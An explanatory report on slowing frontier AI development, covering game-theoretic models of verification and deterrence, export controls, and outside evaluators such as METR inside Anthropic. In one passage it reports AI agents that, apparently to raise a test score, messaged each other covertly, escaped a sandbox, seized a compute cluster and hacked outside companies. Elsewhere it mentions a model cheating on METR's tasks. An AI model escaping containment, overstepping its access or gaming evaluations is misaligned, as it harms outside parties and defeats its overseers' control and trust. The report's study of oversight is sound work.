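# Monitoring, shared standards and export controls in an AI development slowdown

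## Why agreeing to slow down is not enough

A slowdown in AI development, which its supporters usually call "pacing", means deliberately advancing the capabilities of the strongest AI models more slowly than possible. The strongest models at any given time are called frontier models, and only a handful of frontier companies build them. In the United States, these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). During 2026, the heads of several of these companies and more than a thousand of their employees said that the pace may have to slow. Mostly the same people say that no company can slow it alone.

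Agreeing to slow down is not enough because the parties are still competing. A company that holds back while its rivals carry on may lose customers to a better model, and then lose the researchers who want to work on the best one. A country that holds back may lose economic or military ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each still has a reason not to. Two companies can both sincerely want a slowdown and race anyway because each expects the other to.

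Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If only the American companies paused for a year and the Chinese companies kept their pace, the pause would use up most or all of the American lead. But the Chinese companies might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they owe much of their position to following close behind American companies, partly by training their models on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation), and that without this they would trail by 13 or 14 months. There is little evidence for that estimate, but if it is roughly right, the United States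 has more room to slow down alone than people tend to assume. That extra room would not help an American company that slowed down while its American rivals did not.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

### What a slowdown would restrict

Building a frontier model takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run AI models. The most expensive stage is pretraining, when a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. One way to slow frontier development is therefore to limit how much compute a company may use to make models more capable.

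The other target is automated AI research, in which AI systems help develop new AI systems. They write the code for experiments, run them and, increasingly, choose which ones to try. If the resulting systems are better at this work than the previous ones, they speed up the next round. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it accounts for most of the worry about pace in 2026. It is unclear whether its effects are already visible in the speed of progress. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, point out that Anthropic's figures for its recent models suggest a steeper trend, while an independent index kept by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

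Fist and Khan want the rules to name the research activities that carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and shift staff and compute towards applying AI in other fields or making it safer. Under such rules, people would keep using existing models, companies would keep selling them, and the overall rate of invention would not have to fall.

Delaying a finished model's public release is different from slowing AI development, though the two are easy to confuse. ChinaTalk explains that a company that delays its releases but keeps building has not slowed the growth of capabilities. It may even use the unreleased model to develop the next one during the delay.

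Most prominent supporters of a slowdown say they do not want its extreme form, a pause in which capabilities do not advance at all. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describing a temporary slowdown in which AI would still advance much faster than it does today. That would be a slowdown if the alternative were a runaway, because the comparison is with how fast AI could otherwise advance. His description suggests that people who use the word "slowdown" may have quite different speeds in mind, and the industry has not settled how to measure speed either. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reported in November that one candidate is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

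### From the Hugging Face incident to Amodei's plan

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. The company disclosed at the same time that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. An accident at a competitor made the policy idea more urgent.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fist and Khan, copies of unreleased models that were supposedly sealed off from one another found ways to exchange messages. They shared flaws they discovered in software libraries that all of them could reach. Using these flaws, they escaped, took control of an OpenAI computing cluster, and attacked other organisations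 through its internet connection. They were apparently trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its investigation on 26 August.

Although the damage was small, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote afterwards that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. So companies do stop on their own after a scare, but stopping for long, or before a scare, is harder.

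An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure with 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and concedes that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considers this restraint the reason so many people could sign. An informal count there puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. This small minority was unusually senior and included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

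Amodei then proposed some. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his essay of 12 September, gives two reasons for acting now. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other is the Hugging Face incident. Similar but milder things had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast by one well-placed person, who offers no calculation for it. The plan that follows has three steps:

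1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal difficulties and needs government support.
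3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, China above all, as far as they can check compliance.

He later added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should maintain its export controls while it pursues the third step. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence to sell them, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. The November essay also outlines principles for federal legislation.

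### Supporters, sceptics and those who want a full stop

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed the plan within days. According to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, he called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would take them in too, and argued that the company need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety. Elon Musk also expressed support. Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed his proposal. Siegler also noted in August that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

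President Trump is the most powerful sceptic. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes him as sceptical of calls to slow down, and his administration has favoured light regulation in the hope that American AI will outpace China's. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of another after officials examined its capabilities. These measures restrict who gets a model and when, but a government can take them and still want the next model built as fast as possible.

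Financial incentives, like the rivalry with China, work against a slowdown. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Washington and Beijing have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of a shared limit, and Amodei concedes that Chinese cooperation will be hard to get. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that coordination on the necessary scale was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

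Other critics accept the danger, or at least do not dispute it, but distrust the people offering to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei probably means what he says, but objects that every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise any of them when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators; Karpf replies that supervisors sit in banks only because the government requires it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears that a few powerful companies from one country would end up writing the rules for everyone. These are good objections to a slowdown that companies run themselves, but they are much weaker against one that a public authority enforces. Amodei's November essay does ask for legislation, though critics suspect he wants the kind that a market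 leader can accept.

Critics on the opposite side think pacing is too timid. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call for a moratorium on superintelligence that drew more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said of the employees' letter that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would fall, somebody would close the bridge. Amodei holds that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show how much of the dispute is about the goal and how much is about trust between rivals. A full pause might be easier to verify than a slowdown, since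 any large training run would violate it, but every party would have to give up more.

### Verification, assurance and the cost of defecting

Even if the sceptics were persuaded, the agreement would still have to hold despite the competition that made it necessary. A small example shows where it can fail.

Two bakeries on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. Each would close if the other did, but would lose regulars if it closed alone, so they agree with a handshake that both will close.

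Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its commitment. In AI development, training and research happen indoors, and the public sees only the products. A developer could therefore appear to have slowed down while continuing both.

Assurance means giving a party good reason to believe that others will hold back if it does, and that they will not exploit its restraint. Suppose two neighbouring bakers agree to close on Sundays. Knowing that her neighbour stayed closed last Sunday helps a baker only a little in deciding whether to close this Sunday. She also wants to know that they both mean the same thing by "closed", and that if her neighbour does open, she will find out in time to reopen before her regulars switch to the other bakery.

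Defection means breaking the commitment, openly or in secret, and the defection cost is what a party loses by doing so. For a baker who agreed to close on Sundays but opens anyway, that might be a fine from the traders' association, the nuisance of baking in secret, and the neighbour's return to Sunday trading. If Sunday sales bring in more than the baker loses, the agreement will probably fail even when all the bakers can monitor each other.

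Anthropic provided an example on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's own estimate of the lead over Chinese models, although smaller-scale research continued and will recover some of that time. Tech Trenches, a hostile newsletter, points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author does believe that the schedule changed, because the prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. Outsiders therefore had some verification, though it was weak. A rival deciding whether to match the delay had even less assurance, because it learned nothing firm about what Anthropic would do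 in February. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough, so it would risk little beyond embarrassment by ending the delay early.

The mechanisms in Amodei's plan address different parts of this problem. Embedded evaluators mainly help with verification, because they can see what a company is doing. Shared standards and speed limits mainly provide assurance, because a company has less to fear from keeping limits that it knows its rivals are under too. They also give the evaluators something definite to check. Export controls mainly make it less attractive for a country to break an agreement, because a country short of advanced chips needs more time and money for each advance and so gains less by defecting. But if the controls stay in force whether or not China holds back, they give it no added reason to keep a promise.

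## When mutual restraint can hold

How good the checks on a slowdown must be depends on whether each party would still want to cheat if it fully trusted the other. A party that would still want to cheat has to be deterred, while one that would gladly hold back needs reassurance, which usually takes less policing.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, describes the situation with four payoffs. Each of two parties, companies or countries, either holds back or advances. For one of them the payoffs are:

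| | The rival holds back | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | C (mutual restraint) | S (holding back alone) |
| Advance | T (breakout) | R (mutual racing) |

Anyone who supports a slowdown thinks mutual restraint (C) is better for each party than mutual racing (R). R is normally better than stopping alone (S), which leaves a party in the worst position. It is unclear whether racing while the rival holds back (T) is better than C. If it is, the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If C is better, they are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the rival, and the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust.

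Statements by the industry's leaders point to an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. When asked, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. However, someone who secretly hoped to break out of a pause would say the same thing, and a chief executive's preferences may differ from those of the investors or the government.

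In an analysis by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, whether mutual restraint can hold depends on how large the risk of disaster is compared with the profit from a stronger model. When the risk is comparatively small, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does, but when the risk is large, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore also disagree, without noticing, about whether a company would want to stop if its rival did.

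### How much trust an assurance game needs

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then pays pC + (1 − p)S on average, and advancing pays pT + (1 − p)R. Holding back is at least as good when p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S), which rearranges to

p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

If C = 2.5, T = 2.0, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, the numerator is 0.4 and the denominator is 0.9, so a party should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. The threshold rises to 67% if holding back alone is worse, with S at 0 instead of 0.6.

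Both parties have to clear the threshold, though, and each knows that the other has one. A company may be confident that its rival would like a slowdown but doubt whether the rival is confident that the company would like one too.

Fudenberg and Koh study this doubt by letting each company suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong, both companies race until disaster. If it is weak enough, two sensible companies almost never race forever. At levels in between, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its strategy alone.

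Better detection does not always help at these middling levels of trust. It reduces what a side loses by stopping first, since the rival notices sooner and stops too, but it also reduces what a side loses by waiting for the rival to go first. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, and only a larger improvement restores it. So partial verification may be worse than either none or extensive verification, at least in a model where stopping is irreversible.

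### How much detection a dilemma needs

If T is larger than C, no amount of trust helps, because a party that is certain of its rival's restraint gains most by cheating. The prospect of getting caught can help.

Let q be the chance that the rival discovers a breakout in time to respond, and suppose that it responds by racing. The cheat then gets R with probability q and T otherwise. Compliance pays at least as much when C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T, or

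q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the illustrative payoffs T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. They are based on the assumptions that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The payoff from mutual restraint, for example, is C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

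With these payoffs the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. It is this low because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over compliance, while one who is caught loses 1.5. Detection deters cheating only if it would come before the breakout succeeds, so the next step is to work out how much time there is.

### Catch-up time

Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out, for example through distillation. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining capability gap G every month.

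If the leader halts, the follower's own research carries on, but diffusion fades because there is less and less left to copy. The gap shrinks by a + δG per month, and it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a.

T* is the catch-up time in months and is unrelated to the payoff T. The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. With δ at 13.2% a month, catch-up takes ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, which is twice the raw lead of six months. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

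This fits ChinaTalk's argument about distillation but shouldn't count as independent support. Gan takes the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates the share of diffusion from it. Nobody measured either number, and measured estimates of China's lag are separate from both.

### What deterrence costs and who will pay for it

The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus however long the other country needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors in Gan's game turn up evidence of a breakout at random, at an average rate of m findings per month, so the chance of at least one finding inside the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to the required chance of detection gives the minimum monitoring that deters a breakout:

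m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

For the payoffs above, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a 12-month window requires a rate of 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to catch a cheat, but they would still have a 32% chance of doing so within the 12 months.

Monitoring also costs something, and each country can refuse to take part. If each unit of monitoring costs η, a country accepts only if restraint minus the bill still beats a race:

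m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will accept the burden of monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. An agreement can hold if the rate needed to deter both countries is no higher than the rate both will accept. The two rates are equal at a window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, adequate monitoring may still be technically possible, but the countries would rather race than accept the burden.

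### Why time runs out

When both countries pause, the window changes even if the gap between them stays the same, because both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme launched two years into the pause starts with four times the research capacity of one launched on the first day, while the leader has not advanced.

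| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race yields 1.0, so by month 24 the agreement is no longer worth having. Voluntary cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months.

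If monitoring costs half as much, that date moves to month 31.8. The example ends there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months but have only 12, so the agreement cannot start. Slow responses bring the date forward, to month 14.8 if restarting is delayed by one month and to month 10.9 if it is delayed by two.

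Growth in compute matters about as much as any of these factors. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the date is again month 10.9. An agreement that also limited new data centres would therefore delay that date, and one that froze research capacity entirely would keep it from arriving. A rule that covers training but lets both sides keep stockpiling chips does not address the compute growth that causes the problem.

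A follower also catches up sooner when it is more like the leader. One that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost no agreement can begin. Gan is writing about countries, but American frontier companies are closer to this case than to the main one, since Amodei puts them only a few months apart. Their one advantage over countries is that a government can punish them.

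### Slowing down at home while a rival races

Rules that make a country's own AI development safer can make the world less safe. Gan tests two such rules in a scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe at home. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the estimated danger under a limit. A lag lets companies use only models that have reached a certain age for their own AI research. If the follower country is ignored, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65% and the lag lowers it to 68%. When the follower races and its danger is counted, the global risk rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the lag.

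This happens because both rules take effect only once models are already very capable. The leader then spends longer at the most dangerous stage while the follower, whose safety research is half as productive, catches up. Rules that spread the delay more evenly lead to lower risk. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%.

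These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts. If the loser's programme stays dangerous until it too is complete, the risk of catastrophe is 99% in the full-speed race, 99% under the ceiling and 97% under the lag. The perverse effect disappears, but only because catastrophe is almost certain in all three cases. The simulations support the conclusion that a domestic rule can backfire and that its timing matters, but they don't show that domestic rules generally backfire, especially since the simulated follower never reacts to the leader.

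### Where reviews, standards and export controls enter

Outside reviews affect both m, the rate of detection, and η, its cost. The cost matters as much as the rate, because the parties would still race if reviewers could catch every breach but their work cost more than restraint is worth. Embedded evaluators might cost less per finding than inspectors who must negotiate each visit, but Gan offers no evidence on what any real arrangement would cost.

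Shared standards define what counts as a violation, and a clear threshold shortens arguments over whether one occurred. In the game, every finding is true, public and undisputed. In practice, a party that thinks it has caught its rival may spend months arguing about whether a training run broke the rules, which leaves it less time to respond.

Standards can also raise C. Suppose the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and both countries verify it. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the catastrophe risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. If the same cut applies to the 10% risk in the game, C rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and cooperation is supportable until month 25.5. The agreement becomes easier to keep because each side has more to lose if it collapses.

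Export controls lengthen the window by slowing the follower's own research. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security against theft and copying, adds 2.9 months. These changes aren't equally difficult, so the comparison doesn't show which policy is better. Controls may also lower T, if having fewer chips reduces the gain from a breakout. If T fell from 3.2 to 2.9 with everything else unchanged, the critical window would be about 4.3 months by the same formula.

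A country that expects to lose the race anyway gains less from an agreement that preserves its place in it. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower is more tempted to break out, and the last date at which restraint can be supported falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. Export controls that buy time to respond could therefore also make the follower more tempted to cheat, and Gan does not model the two effects together. I suspect this tension matters more for real policy than the exact length of the window.

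### How much weight the numbers can bear

The payoffs are the weakest part. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the results change a lot when other inputs change. The game's catastrophe risks are milder than those in the scenario that supplies the catch-up times. With that scenario's risks, 2.3% if the agreement is kept and 80% in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing. The threat to restart is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. A race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days. The figure of 18.9 months depends on one set of choices and should not be read as a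 forecast of how long a treaty would last.

Whether overtaking a paused leader would be decisive is also debatable. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for all 36 months passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The analysis applies only if a country can use even a temporary lead to do something irreversible.

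Deterrence in this sense also falls far short of security, because a country that breaks out at the threshold still succeeds 68% of the time. That is acceptable against an opponent that calculates correctly and has the assumed payoffs, but worrying against one that overrates its chances or cares more about winning. Reducing the success rate to 10% would take ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings per month at the start of the pause, which is six times what deterrence requires and more than three times what either country would accept.

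Even adequate monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in which each country cheats because it expects the other to. Monitoring turns the dilemma into an assurance game by pushing the expected payoff from cheating below C. The formula for trust then applies again, with the payoffs adjusted for the chance of detection. At a 32% chance of detection, the expected payoff from cheating equals C, so a country would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 50%, the expected payoff is 2.1 from cheating and 0.8 from holding back alone, and the required confidence drops to 33%. Better verification greatly reduces the trust the parties need, which is an argument for doing considerably more of it than the minimum needed for deterrence.

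The game counts only the resources spent on monitoring. It leaves out what a country reveals by letting inspectors in. Gan acknowledges that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this exposure the main reason arms control is rare. Including it would lower the amount of monitoring countries accept. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race that nobody wanted.

### If the parties meet again

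Gan analyses one round of decisions at a time, but repetition usually makes cooperation easier. Suppose two parties face the same dilemma every year, can see what happened last year, and will race forever after any breach. Cheating earns T once and R every year after that, while restraint earns C every year. Restraint is the better choice if each party values next year's payoff at least (T − C)/(T − R) times as much as this year's. This is the same fraction as before, 32% with the same payoffs, because a future loss deters cheating in the same way as a chance of immediate punishment.

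In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when mutual restraint can hold between two AI companies that choose their speed continuously. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable. At high levels, only pacing is stable among strategies that depend solely on the current state. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing.

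In the intermediate region, a company cannot end the race by slowing down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader slows down, lets its rival catch up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and starts racing again. It earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it makes unilateral restraint irrational for a company that cares only about profit.

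The analysis also covers the case where companies can hide their newest models for a fixed time before deploying them, so that a rival learns of a breach late. If the companies face little risk, no degree of openness sustains pacing. At intermediate risk, pacing can survive delays up to a certain length, beyond which a cheater gains so large a lead before the rival responds that cheating is worthwhile. If the risk is great, pacing can survive any delay. This supports giving reviewers access to internal models, since a breach can go on for months before the public sees any product of it.

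The reassuring results on repetition assume a next round in which to punish the cheat, so how far they carry over depends on what a breakout wins. A company that gains a few months of extra sales will face its rivals again next year, but the threat of a future race means little to a country that uses a breakout to gain lasting control. The case for relying on reputation and repeated dealing is therefore much stronger for a breach among companies that leaves the others able to respond than for the breakout that governments fear most.

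### Whether rivals should know where they stand

Someone who verifies a company's compliance by checking its training runs also learns how capable its models are, and it is not obvious that rivals should know this about each other.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. It compares races where each state knows only its own capability with races where both capabilities are public. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. States that discover they are close give up more safety to get ahead.

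Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead improves the odds of finishing first. Public information is safer when luck plays a large part in the outcome, and riskier when a small lead nearly decides it. If recursive self-improvement works as its proponents expect, it would make small leads in AI more decisive.

The historical examples are suggestive at best. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, so openness might have prevented that buildup. With Sputnik, by contrast, a public Soviet success set off the space race, in a field where the Americans were only four months behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it. Building more missiles also isn't quite the same as making each one less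 safely.

The states in the model also cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that information may play a different role when they can, since each side can then make its restraint depend on what it sees the other do. Still, the result suggests that when rivals are close, it may be safer for a reviewer to confirm that a company is keeping to its limits without revealing how good its models are. But someone has to know the size of the gap between rivals to work out how long the response window is.

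## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

Only someone inside a frontier company can tell how capable its newest models are, and therefore how far ahead of its rivals it is. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside reviewers in, on quite different terms. That November, METR published a detailed measurement of how fast Anthropic was progressing, which is the best evidence so far of what a reviewer with deep access can learn.

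### What a reviewer has to see

To judge whether a company has slowed down, a reviewer has to know what the company has been doing for several months and what it plans to do next. This takes a different kind of access from judging whether a finished model is safe, which mostly requires the model, its safeguards and enough time to test both.

Training plans are the obvious first thing for outside reviewers to check. A reviewer with Anthropic's earlier schedule could have confirmed that the company delayed pretraining by six weeks, and the schedule for later runs would have shown whether it planned to make up the lost time.

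A company could announce that it had moved much of its compute to safety research and keep using it for experiments on a stronger model. Records of compute use would reveal this, but they aren't enough by themselves. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up over the past year while the growth of its training compute did not, so a reviewer who checked only compute records would probably have missed the change.

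The reviewer therefore also needs to see unreleased models, which show the current level of capability, and some estimate of how much of the research AI is doing, which gives some indication of how fast that level may rise. AI's share of the research is hard to measure, because lines of code, staff surveys and spending on AI agents each capture only part of it.

Incident records also matter because an agreement that lets a company speed up once its safeguards are good enough gives that company an incentive not to report safeguard failures.

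A reviewer who sees all of this can measure a company's speed, but can't easily say whether it counts as slow without an agreed limit. A company whose models improve twice as fast as last year may still be holding back if they could have improved three times as fast.

### Why tests before release say little about pace

METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before anyone releases them. Such testing is even less useful for measuring the pace of development. Suppose a company finishes training one model in December and a second in March, but releases them in January and July. Outside testers find that the second scores 10 points higher. The gain took three months, but the release dates make it look like six. The tests also provide no information about what the company has built since March.

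Anthropic's recent record shows the same problem. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models under code names. One finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument very hard to sustain and greatly strengthen the case that the acceleration is continuing. Including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace only a little, from about 1.7 times the historical rate, the figure published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to about 1.9 times.

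Pre-release testers can also struggle to measure a model's abilities. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks meant to show how long a job a model can complete. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails and the raw text of the model's reasoning. The result still depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its account.

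### What Anthropic agreed to

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control in negotiations over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the embedded teams, and another would have barred evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened, at least towards some evaluators.

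Anthropic disputed part of this, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved approval rights only for new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that redacting confidential information is standard practice.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's access on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the hardware includes work laptops and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

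For an earlier review at Anthropic, METR (2025) drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers who work this way have to know what to ask for, whereas a team with its own logins and desks at the company can come across things it would not have thought to request.

Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (a model's internal design) remain off limits. Training and compute are not on that list, which matters a good deal for measuring the pace of AI development. However, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives both as examples of commercially sensitive subjects that it can't fully discuss in public. The architecture exclusion could also matter, because a better design can make a model stronger without more compute, and METR might see the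 gain without being able to tell what caused it.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe those redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR (2026) did something similar earlier, in its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It read the unredacted report and assessed, among other things, the general scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

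Anthropic has three tiers of reviewer, and METR is the only one at the top:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the reviewer can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Much the same rights as the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has started talks with others, including Hugging Face.

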